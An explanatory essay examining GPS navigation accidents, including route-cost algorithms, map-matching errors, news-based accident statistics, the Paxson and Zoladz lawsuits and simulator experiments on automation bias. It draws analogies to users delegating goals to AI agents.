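# What Drivers Who Followed GPS into Harm Show about Handing Goals to AI Planners

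## How a navigation system plans, and what the driver still does

A navigation system is a GPS device or map app that finds the user's position, computes a route to a destination and gives instructions along the way. It is one kind of planner, a system that turns a goal into a sequence of steps. The driver carries out the steps, and occasionally this leads to an accident. *Understanding “Death by GPS”* (Lin, Kuehl and colleagues, 2017) collects news reports of such accidents. In one, a man driving at night came to a motorway slip road with a railway track immediately beside it. His device gave the instruction to turn right, and he turned onto the track. Ten kilometres later a train came towards him. He jumped out and survived, but the train destroyed the car.

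Lin and colleagues attribute the mistake to an ambiguous instruction at a confusing spot. If they are right, the route itself could have been sound. But a route can also be unsound when every part of the software works, because of what the software computes.

### From a map to a route

Route finders treat roads as a network of points, mostly junctions, joined by links. Each link is a stretch of road between two points and has a weight, a number such as the time it takes to drive. *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (Bast, Delling and colleagues, 2015) defines the task as finding the path from a start to a target with the lowest total weight.

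A navigation system usually looks for the route that takes the least time. OSRM, an open-source route finder, gives each road a weight, which is its length divided by a rate that the operator sets for that kind of road, and picks the route with the lowest total. That route is the fastest if the rate equals the speed, and the shortest if every road has the same rate. The operator can also add a penalty for turns or exclude a road. The system accounts for danger only if somebody has built it into the weights and penalties or excluded the dangerous road.

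The speeds are often assumptions. Valhalla, another route finder, takes speed limits from OpenStreetMap, a world map maintained by volunteers. Where the map lists no limit, Valhalla uses a default for that class of road.

Suppose a driver wants to get from A to B. One route is a 60 km paved road through P. The other is a 30 km dirt track through T, but the map lists the track as an ordinary minor road and doesn't record its surface. The University of Freiburg's *Table with speeds for the various road types*, a teaching page, gives 60 km/h for a secondary road and 40 km/h for a minor one (“unclassified” in OpenStreetMap). At those speeds, the paved road takes 60 minutes, 25 to P and 35 from P to B. The track takes 45 minutes, 15 to T and 30 from T to B.

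Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard search, lists the places it has reached with the shortest travel time found so far for each, and always continues from the place with the shortest time. From A it reaches T at 15 minutes and P at 25, so it continues from T and reaches B at 45. It then tries P, but that route would reach B only at 60. Only B is left, at 45, so the search ends and returns the route along the track. No unexplored path could be faster, because no link has a negative travel time.

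The guarantee still holds on real networks, which are far larger. Bast and colleagues report that on a road network of Western Europe with 18 million points, an average search takes about 2.2 seconds with the plain algorithm. A method that prepares shortcuts through the network beforehand takes about a tenth of a millisecond. The leading methods all find provably exact solutions, so if one of them returns a bad route, the fault is probably in the costs or the map.

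Now let somebody enter the track's surface as dirt. According to GIScience's *Travel Speeds*, the documentation of the route finder openrouteservice, the software adjusts a road's speed for its surface if the map has one, and where several speed values apply it uses the lowest. Take 20 km/h as the value for dirt:

| Route | Length | Surface in the map | Assumed speed | Computed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
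| Paved road | 60 km | asphalt | 60 km/h | 60 min |
| Track, before the entry | 30 km | none | 40 km/h | 45 min |
| Track, after the entry | 30 km | dirt | 20 km/h | 90 min |

The same search now returns the paved road. One attribute reversed the choice, but only because the penalty was large enough. At 30 km/h, the Freiburg table's speed for unsurfaced roads, the track takes exactly 60 minutes and the two routes tie.

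The algorithm worked correctly both times. In the first run, it found the route with the lowest total cost, based on the costs it had, but that route sent an ordinary car down a dirt track. The corrected cost still treats the track only as slow, though heavy rain may make it impassable. If a traffic jam pushed the paved road past 90 minutes, the search would return the track again.

Only 30–40% of the world's road network has a surface type recorded in OpenStreetMap, according to *Paved or unpaved?* (Randhawa, Aygün and colleagues, 2024). That figure does not cover the commercial maps that many drivers use. The OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Key:surface* page explains that roads for motor vehicles are usually assumed to be paved unless the map marks them otherwise, and warns that this “may be dangerous” in some areas. Even a recorded surface type can mislead. The wiki gives the example of a good unpaved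 road fit for 60 km/h and a bad concrete one fit for 10 km/h; a route finder that favours paved surfaces may choose the concrete road. Some apps let drivers exclude unpaved roads, but Waze's help page *Avoid unpaved roads* notes that such roads may still appear in a route, depending on what else is available.

### Placing the car on the road

To give instructions, the system also has to locate the car on the route. GPS positions are off by some metres, and sometimes by much more among tall buildings. Map matching identifies which road the car is on, and its simplest form moves each measured position to the nearest road. Newson and Krumm (2009), in *Hidden Markov Map Matching Through Noise and Sparseness*, explain that this goes wrong near junctions, where a small error puts the car on a side street it never entered.

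Newson and Krumm's method considers a series of GPS positions together, scoring both the possible roads and the moves between them. A road scores lower the farther it is from the measured position, in proportion to exp(−½(d/σ)²), where d is the distance and σ is the typical size of a GPS error. A move from one road to the next scores lower the more the driving distance differs from the straight-line distance between the two measurements, in proportion to exp(−Δ/β), where Δ is that difference and β is a constant fitted to real drives. The method then picks the sequence of roads with the highest product of scores. They tested it on an 80 km drive around Seattle. The published version works on a finished drive, but they expected a variant to suit navigation in a moving car.

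This calculation includes only roads on the map, so it cannot match a car to a railway track. If a car is driving on a track a few metres from a parallel road, each measured position is close to the road, and the distance between measurements is about what it would be on the road. Both scores are therefore good, and the screen shows the car making normal progress along the road.

Lin and colleagues think something like this likely happened in three other incidents in their collection, in which people drove along a railway track parallel to a road. All three happened in the evening, when the surroundings would have been harder to see. They infer this from news reports, and do not make the same inference about the man at the slip road. They suggest that the system match less freely where two lines on the map run close together, and ask the driver to look outside when a small mismatch persists.

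In the last step, the system turns the route into instructions. "Turn right" gives a direction, and its timing indicates roughly where to turn. When two openings on the right are close together, the driver has to work out which one to take. In Oxnard, California, in February 2015, a man using Google Maps before dawn meant to turn right into a street but turned onto the railway line 57 feet before it. His truck got stuck after about 80 feet. In *Train and Truck Crash on Railroad Right-of-Way and Subsequent Fire* (2016), the US National Transportation Safety Board noted that the app had no data on level crossings, and concluded that the driver would have been less likely to make the turn if it had. The board gave the probable cause as acute fatigue, since he had been awake for more than 24 hours, and unfamiliarity with the area. It said only that it was possible he had relied on the app.

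Instructions have become more specific since then. In the United States, Google has introduced spoken directions that name landmarks, such as “turn right after the Thai Siam Restaurant”. It chooses the landmarks by comparing its list of places with street-level photographs.

### What the driver keeps

This is route delegation, in which the person sets the destination and carries out each step while the machine chooses the path. The driver still controls the destination and the brake, can see the road, and has time between instructions.

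Knowing the destination lets the driver notice when a road leads somewhere else. The view of the road matters most, because it does not come from the map. On the 30 km track in the example, anyone who looks can see the surface that is missing from the database. The brake works because an instruction to turn has no effect until the driver turns the wheel, and ignoring it takes no skill or permission. The time between instructions lets the driver use the other three, by slowing down, reading a sign or turning round.

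None of these is certain to work. The crossing at Oxnard had an advance warning sign 355 feet before the rails, a sign against stopping on the tracks, and street lights that worked when investigators tested them two days later. The gates were up and the warning lights were off because no train was near. About 12 minutes passed between the truck getting stuck and the collision. That is a long time in driving, but the driver could no longer undo the turn. He told police that he had tried to push the truck clear and call for help, but had panicked and could not. He escaped on foot, but the crash killed the train's engineer and injured 32 other people on board.

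These failures can be failures of checking or of intervention. Checking means comparing a plan or a step with independent evidence before acting on it or letting it run. Intervention means stopping, changing or taking over a plan in time to alter the outcome. A person can notice an error too late to intervene. In 2010, another driver turned onto the rails at the same Oxnard crossing. According to the NTSB, she realised where she was and began to back up, but a train hit her car at low speed.

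Psychologists who study automation describe several ways people fail to check a machine. Automation bias is acting on a machine's advice, or failing to act without it, instead of checking other available evidence. An example would be a driver who sees rails ahead but turns because of the instruction. Complacency is monitoring a usually reliable machine less than its possible failures warrant, as when a driver stops reading road signs after a hundred good routes. Deskilling is slowly losing an ability, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the task. Someone who has always followed instructions may not know which direction the town is in, and so may have nothing to check a strange instruction against. Accident reports seldom show which of these was involved, and tiredness or darkness can cause the same wrong turn.

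### From routes to goals

Language models are now part of map apps. Daniel (2026), in *How we're reimagining Maps with Gemini*, announced a Google Maps feature that answers questions about places in conversation. A driver who uses it to pick a restaurant still does the driving. An AI agent is a language model that also plans and carries out steps with tools such as a browser, a payment account or a command line. People use agents to book travel, buy goods and write code. This is called goal delegation, in which the person states the outcome they want and the machine interprets it, chooses the steps and carries them out. Somebody who asks an agent for a cheap flight to Lisbon on Friday leaves it to decide what counts as cheap and whether a six-hour stopover is acceptable. If the agent has a card number, it can also pay for the flight.

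The agent, like the route finder, may reason correctly from the information it has and still produce a bad plan. If the airline's page omits the fact that the fare excludes luggage, the ticket listed as cheapest may end up costing more than another, much as the track with no recorded surface came out as the fastest road. But while the driver can see the road, the traveller may see only the confirmation. How far the comparison holds depends on which of the driver's safeguards (the known destination, the view of the road, the brake and the time between instructions) failed in the accidents, and which of them a user of an AI agent still has.

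## What accident reports and court files show

Lin and colleagues asked police departments and US federal safety agencies, and found that nobody keeps an official register of accidents in which a navigation system played a part. They then turned to news reports, which public health researchers had used to study rare events such as murder-suicides and collisions between cars and wheelchairs. Court files contain other evidence, such as dated emails to the company that runs the map, but cover far fewer accidents.

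### 158 accidents from the news

Lin and colleagues searched LexisNexis, a news database, for stories in English published in 2010 or later, and refined their keywords until about four in ten results were relevant. That gave them 408 articles. Two researchers read them all and removed the many opinion columns about drivers and their devices. When articles described the same accident, they kept the more detailed one. This left 158 articles.

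Two team members with degrees in both geography and computer science then classified the stories. They developed the categories using 10 articles, then both classified the same 40 as a test before dividing up the rest. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the share of articles on which they agreed and c is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. Their kappa ranged from 0.69 to 0.95, and was 0.79 for the technological cause.

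Those values are good, but they only show that two experts read an article the same way. The article may still be wrong. A man caught after driving more than 10 km the wrong way along an Australian highway blamed his navigation device. He may have been right, but a driver in that position has a strong motive to blame the device even if it wasn't at fault.

The accidents killed 52 people, two of them children. According to the paper's table, 44 accidents were fatal (the text once gives 45) and another 23 caused serious injury. The other 91 caused neither death nor serious injury. Of the 158 accidents, 90 were crashes, 31 left people stranded or stuck, 25 were long detours, 7 involved driving on the wrong side of the road and 5 involved trespassing. One detour took a group of skiers to Plagne, 715 km from their intended destination, the Alpine resort of La Plagne.

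The coders also recorded what had gone wrong in the technology, where the article gave enough information:

| What went wrong | Accidents | Share of the 120 with a coded cause | Share of all 158 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong road attribute | 64 | 53% | 41% |
| Unclear instruction or display | 18 | 15% | 11% |
| Unexplained or wrong route preference | 18 | 15% | 11% |
| Wrong destination chosen among similar names | 8 | 7% | 5% |
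| Place name or address put in the wrong spot | 7 | 6% | 4% |
| Missing or wrong road or other map object | 5 | 4% | 3% |
| No cause coded | 38 | | 24% |

Attributes are the recorded properties of a road, such as its surface or the height of a bridge above it. If none of the 38 uncoded accidents involved an attribute, the true share is 41%, and if all of them did, it is 65%. (Lin and colleagues write elsewhere that the coders could classify over 90% of the accidents on every major dimension except whether the driver was local. That does not fit a total of 120.)

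Of the 64 attribute problems, 30 concerned physical characteristics such as width and surface, and 17 concerned clearance height. This is the same fault as in the dirt track example, where the road exists but the map lacks the one fact that should have ruled it out. Truck drivers encountered this fault more than other drivers did. Closures and broken bridges feature in some of the best-known stories, but only 3 accidents involved a temporary blockage and 2 a limitation of a bridge.

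### What the numbers can and cannot support

Lin and colleagues compared the crashes in the collection with a representative sample of crashes reported to the police in the United States. Single-vehicle crashes made up 57% of the crashes in the collection (51 of 90) and 15% of those in the US sample. Collisions with buildings, walls, guardrails and low bridges made up 42% of the crashes in the collection and less than 2% of those in the US sample.

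Part of the difference is probably real, since a navigation system without clearance heights will route trucks under low bridges. Another part may come from news coverage. Newspapers run stories and photographs of trucks wedged under bridges, but they usually don't cover a driver who brakes late for a turn and gets hit from behind. When they do, they may not mention the navigation system.

Lin and colleagues report that 78% of the accidents involved people from outside the area and 22% involved locals. These percentages are based on only about 100 accidents, because the coders could not tell where the driver came from in 37% of cases. The share of non-locals in the whole collection could therefore be anywhere from 49% to 86%.

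Even an exact share of the accidents would not give visitors' risk, because nobody counted the trips people made with a device running. If visitors also made 78% of those trips, they would have accidents at the same rate per trip as locals. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that use probably rises away from home, but they still conclude that non-local drivers run a substantially greater risk. The accident count does not establish this, though it may well be true, since a visitor has less to check an instruction against.

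The same gap prevents any estimate of how dangerous navigation systems are overall. The 52 deaths are a minimum, because the search covered only one language and drew 97% of its articles from five countries. Newspapers favour fatal accidents, so these are overrepresented in the collection. But the collection misses accidents in which a driver died alone and nobody knew that a device was giving directions. Lin and colleagues also note that navigation systems have probably saved many lives, for instance by guiding people to emergency services.

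### Did the drivers obey blindly?

People usually explain these accidents by saying that the driver obeyed the machine and stopped thinking. Lin and colleagues found many such comments in the news reports. One observer wondered why drivers “wouldn’t question driving into a puddle that doesn’t seem to end”. This explanation assumes that the evidence was in view and the driver was free to look at it. The coders did not record whether a driver could have seen the hazard, so we can test this assumption on individual accidents but can't calculate the percentage in which it holds.

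Some drivers certainly had evidence in front of them that the route was wrong. A tourist drove a rental car across a beach and into the sea. A woman in Belgium heading for a nearby railway station ended up in Croatia, after passing road signs in several languages. Another woman, who drove into a swamp, said, "This was the road it told me to take." She said she didn't know the area and had thought it was okay.

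This looks like automation bias, but her explanation also gives a reason for trusting the device. She knew she was unfamiliar with the area and assumed the device had the information she lacked. A British family in Australia reasoned similarly when their device sent them down an unsealed road. They followed it because they thought it was a significant shortcut, but torrential rain turned the road to mud and they were stuck for four days.

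A strange road can mean that the GPS has made a mistake or that it has found a better route, and a driver who notices the road still has to decide which. Shortcuts look strange to anyone who doesn't know them, so a driver who has already taken a few good ones may see an odd turn as a sign that the device is working well.

A Canadian couple driving in Nevada were offered several kinds of route by their device and chose the "shortest path", which included a little-maintained road. They got lost and were stranded for 49 days, according to Lin and colleagues, and the husband died during that time.

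The couple had chosen between route options, but the menu didn't show what the choice involved. A search for the shortest route counts a kilometre of neglected track the same as a kilometre of motorway, and most people who pick "shortest" probably expect a slightly shorter drive on ordinary roads. Lin and colleagues therefore classify the accident as a problem of route preference. They contrast it with everyday complaints about navigation systems, in which drivers want more choice of route. This couple would have been safer without the option they chose.

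These drivers could see that the road was poor, but not how far it went on or whether it got worse. Evidence of trouble builds up slowly on such a road while the way back gets longer, and weather can then close it in both directions. In the collection, strandings were more common than expected on dirt roads and in severe weather, and both associations were statistically significant. A medical student from Quebec spent three days in the snow on a logging road after following a GPS route.

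Other drivers had very little visible warning. A woman driving at night came to a roundabout, where her GPS told her to take the first left turn. The first opening on the left was a freeway exit ramp, which she was not allowed to enter, and the first legal left came after it. She followed the instruction literally, drove onto the freeway against the traffic, and died. A better-worded instruction would have helped her more than a warning to stay alert, although she might have been able to see a no-entry sign in her headlights, if there was one.

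Distraction played a part in 21 of the fatal accidents, close to half. In five of these, according to Lin and colleagues, people were using a feature they didn't need for driving. One driver killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map. Another hit and killed a pedestrian while adjusting her device in an unfamiliar area. The directions may have been correct in both cases, and these drivers were not following a bad plan. But the device had drawn their eyes away from the road, where a driver would also see evidence that a plan was bad.

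Distraction was associated with severity in the collection (χ² = 19.2 with 2 degrees of freedom, significant after correction for multiple tests). Some of this association may come from how newspapers learn about accidents. Police want to know what the driver was doing when someone dies, and newspapers report what they find, but there may be no such inquiry when a driver only scrapes a wall.

Blind obedience therefore poorly explains a large part of the deaths and only partly explains several of the strandings. It fits best where the hazard was obvious and the driver had time to react, as on the beach. Even then, we can seldom tell from a news report whether the driver failed to look, or looked but trusted the device more than what they saw.

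### Philip Paxson's drive home

The death of Philip Paxson in 2022 is better documented than most because his widow sued. Paxson, a 47-year-old medical device salesman, had stayed behind to clean up after a children's birthday party in Hickory, North Carolina, while his wife drove their daughters home. She said he entered the directions home into Google Maps shortly before he left, according to WCNC, a local television station. The 4.3-mile route, a drive of about ten minutes, crossed Snow Creek on a bridge that had partly collapsed in 2013. His car went off the edge and fell about 20 feet into the creek, where he drowned. The family's lawyers said more than ten hours passed before anyone found him, WSOC-TV (2023) reported.

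State troopers reported no barriers or warning signs at the washed-out road, according to WHYY's *Google sued for negligence after man drove off collapsed bridge* (2023). The State Patrol said neither state nor local officials maintained the bridge, and the original developer's company had dissolved. According to the patrol's account in Mahoning Matters' *Dad of 2 died after driving off collapsed bridge, family says* (2023), barricades normally stood there, but they were missing after an act of vandalism and nobody had replaced them by that night.

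The rest comes mainly from the complaint, which Alicia Paxson filed on 19 September 2023 against Google, its parent company Alphabet, and two companies and a man whom she holds responsible for the bridge. The complaint is one side's account, and it alleges that Google knew the bridge had washed away. A resident of Hickory reported this through the "Suggest an edit" feature of Google Maps in September 2020 and again in November. The complaint reproduces Google's email replies, which listed the resident's reports as "in review".

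The emails are strong evidence that a report reached Google two years before the accident, but what the company did with it is only alleged. Alicia Paxson claims that Google did nothing, that other residents had also written, and that the company could have noticed from its own traffic data that no car had crossed the bridge since 2013. Her lawyers reported the collapse to Google again ten days after the death. According to the complaint, the map still showed the bridge as passable in April 2023.

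Google expressed sympathy and told reporters that it was reviewing the lawsuit. *Lawsuit filed against Google, Private Road Owners* (2023), an announcement by the law firm Saltz Mongeluzzi Bendesky, gives the docket number as 23CV026335-910. These reports all date from the week of the filing, so they contain no detailed defence or outcome, and her claims about Google's conduct remain allegations.

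Techdirt's *Can Google Be Held Liable For Man Who Died Following Google Maps* (2023) argues against Google's liability on the grounds that a car has headlights and an attentive driver should have noticed that a large section of the bridge was missing. According to the complaint, though, Paxson was driving in the rain at about 11 p.m. on an unlit road.

Paxson would have needed to see the gap early enough to stop. A car's stopping distance is vt + v²/2a, where v is its speed, t is the driver's reaction time and a is the rate of braking. Paxson's speed is not in the complaint, so this calculation assumes 15 metres per second (about 34 mph), a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 5 metres per second squared on a wet road. The car would travel 22.5 metres before the driver braked and another 22.5 before it stopped. The driver would therefore have to recognise the gap from 45 metres away,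 in the rain, with nothing in front of it to reflect the light. At half that speed, about 17 metres would be enough. An investigator could measure how far away the edge was visible, but the news reports mention no such test.

He had some other evidence about the route, because he had driven his daughters to the party earlier that day and must have reached the house without crossing the gap. He could have gone back the same way if he remembered it, but he would have needed a reason to prefer it. He had never been to that house before, and the complaint describes him as generally unfamiliar with the neighbourhood. The family had moved to Hickory in the summer of 2020. He was ten minutes from home and might well count as a local driver in Lin and colleagues' terms, but he did not know about the gap.

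People who lived near the bridge had that knowledge. Some had tried to get the bridge repaired or blocked, and at least one had tried to correct the map. By the time Paxson left the party, the bridge had gone unrepaired for nine years, the barricades were missing and, if the complaint is right, Google had received two reports without correcting the map. His own look at the road was the last of several checks, and it came under the worst conditions. Even if he had braked in time, he would have protected only himself, and the same route would have endangered the next driver until somebody changed the map or put up a barrier. After he died, neighbours placed concrete barriers there themselves.

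### A route with nothing to see

The Star's *Lawsuit* (2024) describes a complaint that a Los Angeles couple filed in California that January over a hazard that headlights could not have revealed. In October 2023, Jason and Katharine Zoladz were driving a rental car to Cape Town International Airport with Google Maps, which routed them through Nyanga, a township with a high rate of violent crime. When they stopped at a red light, armed men surrounded the car. One threw a paving brick through the window, which broke Jason Zoladz's jaw and knocked him unconscious. The men robbed the couple and left them to find help on their own.

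The road was paved and open, and the traffic light worked. The couple allege that gangs chose the road partly because Google Maps sent tourists along it, and partly because congestion made it hard to get away. If so, a visitor could not have recognised the danger in advance or done much once it appeared. Only someone with information from outside the car could have directed them away from it.

Their lawsuit is about who had that information. The couple say a US consular official told them that American and South African officials had been trying for some time to get Google to stop using the route. They also allege that Cape Town officials had sought a meeting with the company. DW's *South Africa turns to Google in bid to curb crime* also reports a request from the authorities, but dates it after several attacks, including one in November on a US tourist whose GPS had led him into Nyanga by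 the shortest route. He was shot in the face an hour after landing. The Zoladzes would therefore have to prove that Google had received a warning before their trip in October.

A spokesman for Google told reporters that the company weighs factors such as road size, directness and estimated travel time, none of which relates to robbery. Three weeks after the attack on the couple, Google announced that it would route drivers around Nyanga, as Fin24 (2024) reported. The change shows that the company could act on such a warning, but not that it had a legal duty to.

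Google denied having one. In April 2024 it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it has no control over neighbourhoods and could not stop recommending travel through large urban areas without a "profound" effect on them. The objection is serious because, unlike a closed bridge, Nyanga is a place where people live and work, and a map that steers visitors away may cost them business. A narrower remedy would be to warn drivers and let them choose, which would at least give a tourist something to check. The dismissal request is the latest step Fin24 reported in the case.

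### Does a map maker owe its users a safe route?

Lauren Rosenberg was following walking directions from Google Maps in Park City, Utah, when a car hit her on a rural highway with heavy traffic and no sidewalk. She sued the driver and Google. In May 2011 a Utah trial court dismissed her claims against Google because it found that the company owed her no duty of care, which a negligence claim requires.

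The Volokh Conspiracy's *Utah Trial Court Rejects “Negligent Directions” Claim Against Google* reprints much of the decision, in which the judge considered four factors. The relationship between Google and a user was too loose to create a duty. Harm was foreseeable, which favoured Rosenberg. But injury was unlikely, because a pedestrian who looks for cars will usually cross safely, and Google did not have to anticipate that somebody would cross without looking. Public policy strongly favoured Google. The judge thought investigating every part of every route would be an onerous burden, and worried that a duty on Google would weaken pedestrians' duty to look out for themselves.

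That last argument is a legal version of the view that these accidents are the user's fault. It is strongest when the user can see the danger, as people usually can with an approaching car. Rosenberg's lawyer said that Google had given her no warning, but a Google spokeswoman said in Associated Press' *Woman sues Google over Utah walking directions* (2010) that every version of the service carried a notice that walking routes might lack sidewalks. A walking path ran along the other side of the road, but the lawyer said that snow had made it useless.

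The judge treated Google as a publisher. Courts had already refused to hold the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia responsible for errors in it, and anyone who entered the same start and destination as Rosenberg would get the same directions. This reasoning fits modern navigation systems less well, because they compute routes from current traffic, and two people who enter the same trip an hour apart may get different directions. A plan that an AI agent draws up from one person's emails and calendar would resemble an encyclopedia even less.

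Lowering the Bar's *Judge Dismisses Google-Walking-Directions Case* (2011) notes a few cases in which courts held makers of aeronautical charts liable for defects, and distinguishes those charts as technical material for a limited group of users. Another difference may be that a pilot in cloud has little besides the chart and the instruments to go by. In that respect Paxson, on an unlit road in the rain, was closer to the pilot than to a pedestrian at the side of a highway.

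The Rosenberg decision comes from a single trial court and does not bind judges in North Carolina or California. The court relied on ordinary negligence law and did not decide whether free-speech law protects Google's directions, as the lawyer Venkat Balasubramani points out in *Injured Pedestrian Can’t Sue Google for Providing Faulty Map Information* (2011). Balasubramani adds that even if Google had owed Rosenberg a duty, she would have had serious difficulty proving that the directions caused her injury. Alicia Paxson might face the same difficulty, since Google can point to the missing barricades and to whoever should have kept the bridge closed.

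Companies can also invoke Section 230, a US law that shields online services from liability for what their users post, but the protection has limits. In *Lemmon v. Snap*, parents sued after a fatal crash in which the car had reached 123 mph. They argued that a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed on a photo encouraged reckless driving. A federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 did not block the claim. EFF, a digital rights group, agreed, because the harm did not come from other users' speech. A route that Google computes is not another user's speech either, so an injured driver might be able to make the same argument.

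A plaintiff who gets past Section 230 must still win the case. Snapchat settled a separate suit over the filter in October 2026, on the eve of the trial, without admitting liability (Manins, 2026, *Snapchat settles lawsuit over the app's discontinued speed filter*), so no jury decided whether the design had caused that crash. The EU Court of Justice has ruled on a navigation service that relays drivers' alerts about roadside checks. EFF's *New EU Court of Justice Ruling on Platform Liability* (2026) criticises the court for taking too broad a view of when a service controls what its users post. The case did not involve an injury, but it bears on how far a navigation company can present itself as a neutral carrier of its users' reports.

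The Paxson and Zoladz lawsuits differ from Rosenberg's mainly in the claim that somebody had warned Google about the particular place. The Utah judge used a rule of thumb called the Hand formula, after the American judge Learned Hand. A precaution is reasonable if B < P × L, where B is its cost, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the harm. B is enormous if the precaution is to inspect every walking route in the world, and P is tiny for any one stretch of road. A specific report lowers B because the company has to inspect only one place, and raises P because the company has reason to think that place is dangerous.

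Suppose checking a report costs $100, an unmarked gap in a road has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone in a given year, and the court values the loss at $5 million. The expected loss is $5,000 a year, fifty times the cost of checking. These figures are invented, and Google could object that they ignore reports that turn out to be trivial, mistaken or malicious. If only one report in a hundred reveals such a danger, the company spends $10,000 for each one it finds. That equals the expected loss over two years, and just over two years passed between the first report about Snow Creek and Paxson's death.

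## Experiments in which people were given wrong guidance

News reports of accidents leave out the drivers who got a bad instruction and ignored it. In an experiment, everyone gets the same wrong instruction and the researchers count how many follow it. They can also vary one condition, such as whether the participants know the town, and see whether the count changes. The drawback is that participants lose little by making a mistake in a simulator, usually a few dollars at most.

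People might check guidance less after a long run of success, in unfamiliar surroundings, when other tasks compete for their attention, or when a suggestion arrives before they have thought about the problem. The evidence is much better for some of these conditions than for others.

### A run of correct instructions

*Impact of Device Reliability and Route Exposure on Navigational Performance* (Kennedy, Bliss and Nunes) describes a 2013 simulator experiment by Kennedy and Bliss that closely resembles the accidents in the news. A navigation aid gave drivers five correct instructions, then told them to make an illegal left turn. Despite clear signs, 79.5% of participants made the turn. Of those, 72.7% (about 58% of all participants) said they turned because of the device.

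The device's five correct instructions may have led people to trust the sixth, which was illegal, but they might have obeyed it just as readily at the first junction. Testing this would require a second group that got the illegal instruction first, and Kennedy and colleagues mention no such group. A turn in a simulator also carries no fine or danger, and some participants may have thought that following the device was part of the task.

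People have also followed a machine that had already guided them badly. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech report an experiment in which participants first used a robot in an ordinary task, and it guided some of them badly. The researchers then set off fire alarms and released artificial smoke, and the participants chose whether to follow the robot's instructions. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* (2016), Robinette said the team had thought some people would trust the robot, but "we didn’t expect 100 percent of people would".

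So a machine doesn't need a good record for people to follow it, at least in an apparent emergency. Smoke and alarms leave little time to think, and a person may reasonably assume that a robot in a burning building has some information about the exits. Participants may also have guessed that a university would not let its own robot lead them into danger. Robinette's team called the evidence preliminary.

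Kennedy and colleagues instead told people how reliable the navigation aid was. They showed 41 students the best route through a simulated city, then asked them to play ambulance drivers collecting three patients. Each student drove twice, once with an aid described as 75% reliable and once with one described as 95% reliable. On both drives, the fourth instruction departed from the route they had studied but still led to the right place.

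The stated reliability made no significant difference to any of the seven measures, which included speed, distance and time taken. Practice cut the average time from 551 seconds on the first drive to 442 on the second. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that experience with the route and the aid mattered more than the stated percentage.

That may be right, but the experiment could have missed a sizeable effect. Drivers took 27 seconds longer on average with the "75%" aid, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 61 seconds faster to 114 seconds slower. None of the seven measures directly recorded whether a driver obeyed the fourth instruction. It is therefore plausible that a long run of success affects drivers, but neither of these driving experiments isolates that effect.

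### Drivers who knew the town

In Lin and colleagues' collection, most drivers whose origin the coders could determine were visitors. An experiment by Kantowitz, Hanowski and Kantowitz gives better evidence on whether knowing the area changes how people use guidance. They published it in a journal as *Driver acceptance of unreliable traffic information in familiar and unfamiliar settings*, and the Federal Highway Administration's *Development of Human Factors Guidelines for Advanced Traveler Information Systems* (1998) describes it more fully.

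The 48 participants, aged 18 to 35, all knew Seattle. One screen showed them video of the road and another showed a map. Each trip had seven stretches of road, and before driving a stretch they had to ask the system whether its traffic was light or heavy. They started each trip with $15, lost up to $2.14 for each stretch that wasn't on the best route, and lost half of their remaining money each time they met heavy traffic, so two traffic jams alone would cost them $11.25.

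Everyone made two trips in Seattle and two in an invented city with the same network of roads. All the traffic reports were correct on the first two trips. On the last two, the system gave one group wrong reports for two of the seven stretches (71% accuracy) and the other group wrong reports for four (43%).

When the reports were correct, drivers lost an average of $10.34 per trip in Seattle and $8.67 in the invented city. They had asked for about the same number of reports in both, so the Seattle drivers had the information but used it less. They also rated their confidence in their own judgement higher in Seattle, at 77 out of 100 compared with 72. Kantowitz and colleagues suspect that they relied on their own beliefs about the city's traffic and discounted the system's reports.

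This supports the idea that people depend more on guidance in an unfamiliar place. It doesn't show that locals are better at checking guidance, though, because ignoring good advice cost them $1.67 a trip here. Calibrated trust means trusting a plan when it is right and distrusting it when it is wrong, and these drivers seem to have trusted the system less even when it was right.

When the guidance was wrong, drivers' losses rose less in Seattle than in the invented city. The researchers think this is because a driver could lose only about $13 on a trip, and the Seattle drivers were already closer to that limit. The smaller rise therefore may not mean that they were better protected.

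Drivers who lost money after a false report also had not necessarily failed to check it. They couldn't see the next stretch until they had committed to it, and because the city was invented, they had no knowledge of their own to compare with the report. In this respect they were more like the couple in Nyanga than the tourist who drove into the sea.

Earlier studies disagreed about whether familiarity with an area affects how much advice drivers accept. According to the Federal Highway Administration report, Bonsall and Parry (1991) found that people accepted less advice as they got to know an invented road network, while Allen and colleagues (1991) found no effect on a real one in southern California. The report suggests that none of Allen's drivers may have known the area well. The Seattle experiment avoided that problem, but its two cities differed in their video scenes as well as in how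 well people knew them. There is therefore direct experimental evidence that familiarity changes how much people use a machine's advice, but it is still an inference that familiarity helps them catch bad advice.

### People who stop using the machine

In the Seattle experiment, drivers rated their trust in the system after every stretch. Trust fell after a wrong report and recovered when correct reports followed, but it recovered less in the group that got four wrong reports out of seven (43% accuracy). The researchers judged the system still acceptable to drivers at 71% accuracy. At 43%, drivers trusted the system less than they trusted themselves, and the researchers take this to mean that the drivers would have preferred their own solutions.

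Drivers also asked more questions when the reports were unreliable, about 35 per trip compared with 27 when every report was correct. The researchers call this a reasonable strategy, but asking the same unreliable system again is not really a way to check its answers.

Kennedy and colleagues cite several other studies in which people went further and abandoned the machine. Sorkin (1988) reported that pilots had switched off critical cockpit alarms because of frequent false alarms. Muir and Moray (1996) and Wiegmann, Rich and Zhang (2001) found that people tend to give up on devices they consider incompetent. Lost trust is hard to regain, because someone who has stopped using a device can't see it improve.

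Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) found that people lost more trust in a machine when it failed at a task they thought was easy. A navigation system that directs a car into a lake would probably lose the driver's trust at once. If it routes the car over a closed bridge, the driver may not be able to recognise the mistake until the bridge comes into view.

People sometimes abandon a machine over a few false alarms, yet sometimes follow a robot that has already misled them. The difference may be whether they have an alternative. In the Seattle experiment, trust fell below self-confidence only in the city the drivers knew, where they had their own ideas about the traffic. The people in the smoke may have had no plan they preferred to the robot's. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to settle this, but this explanation would also fit the woman in the swamp, who said she didn't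 know the area.

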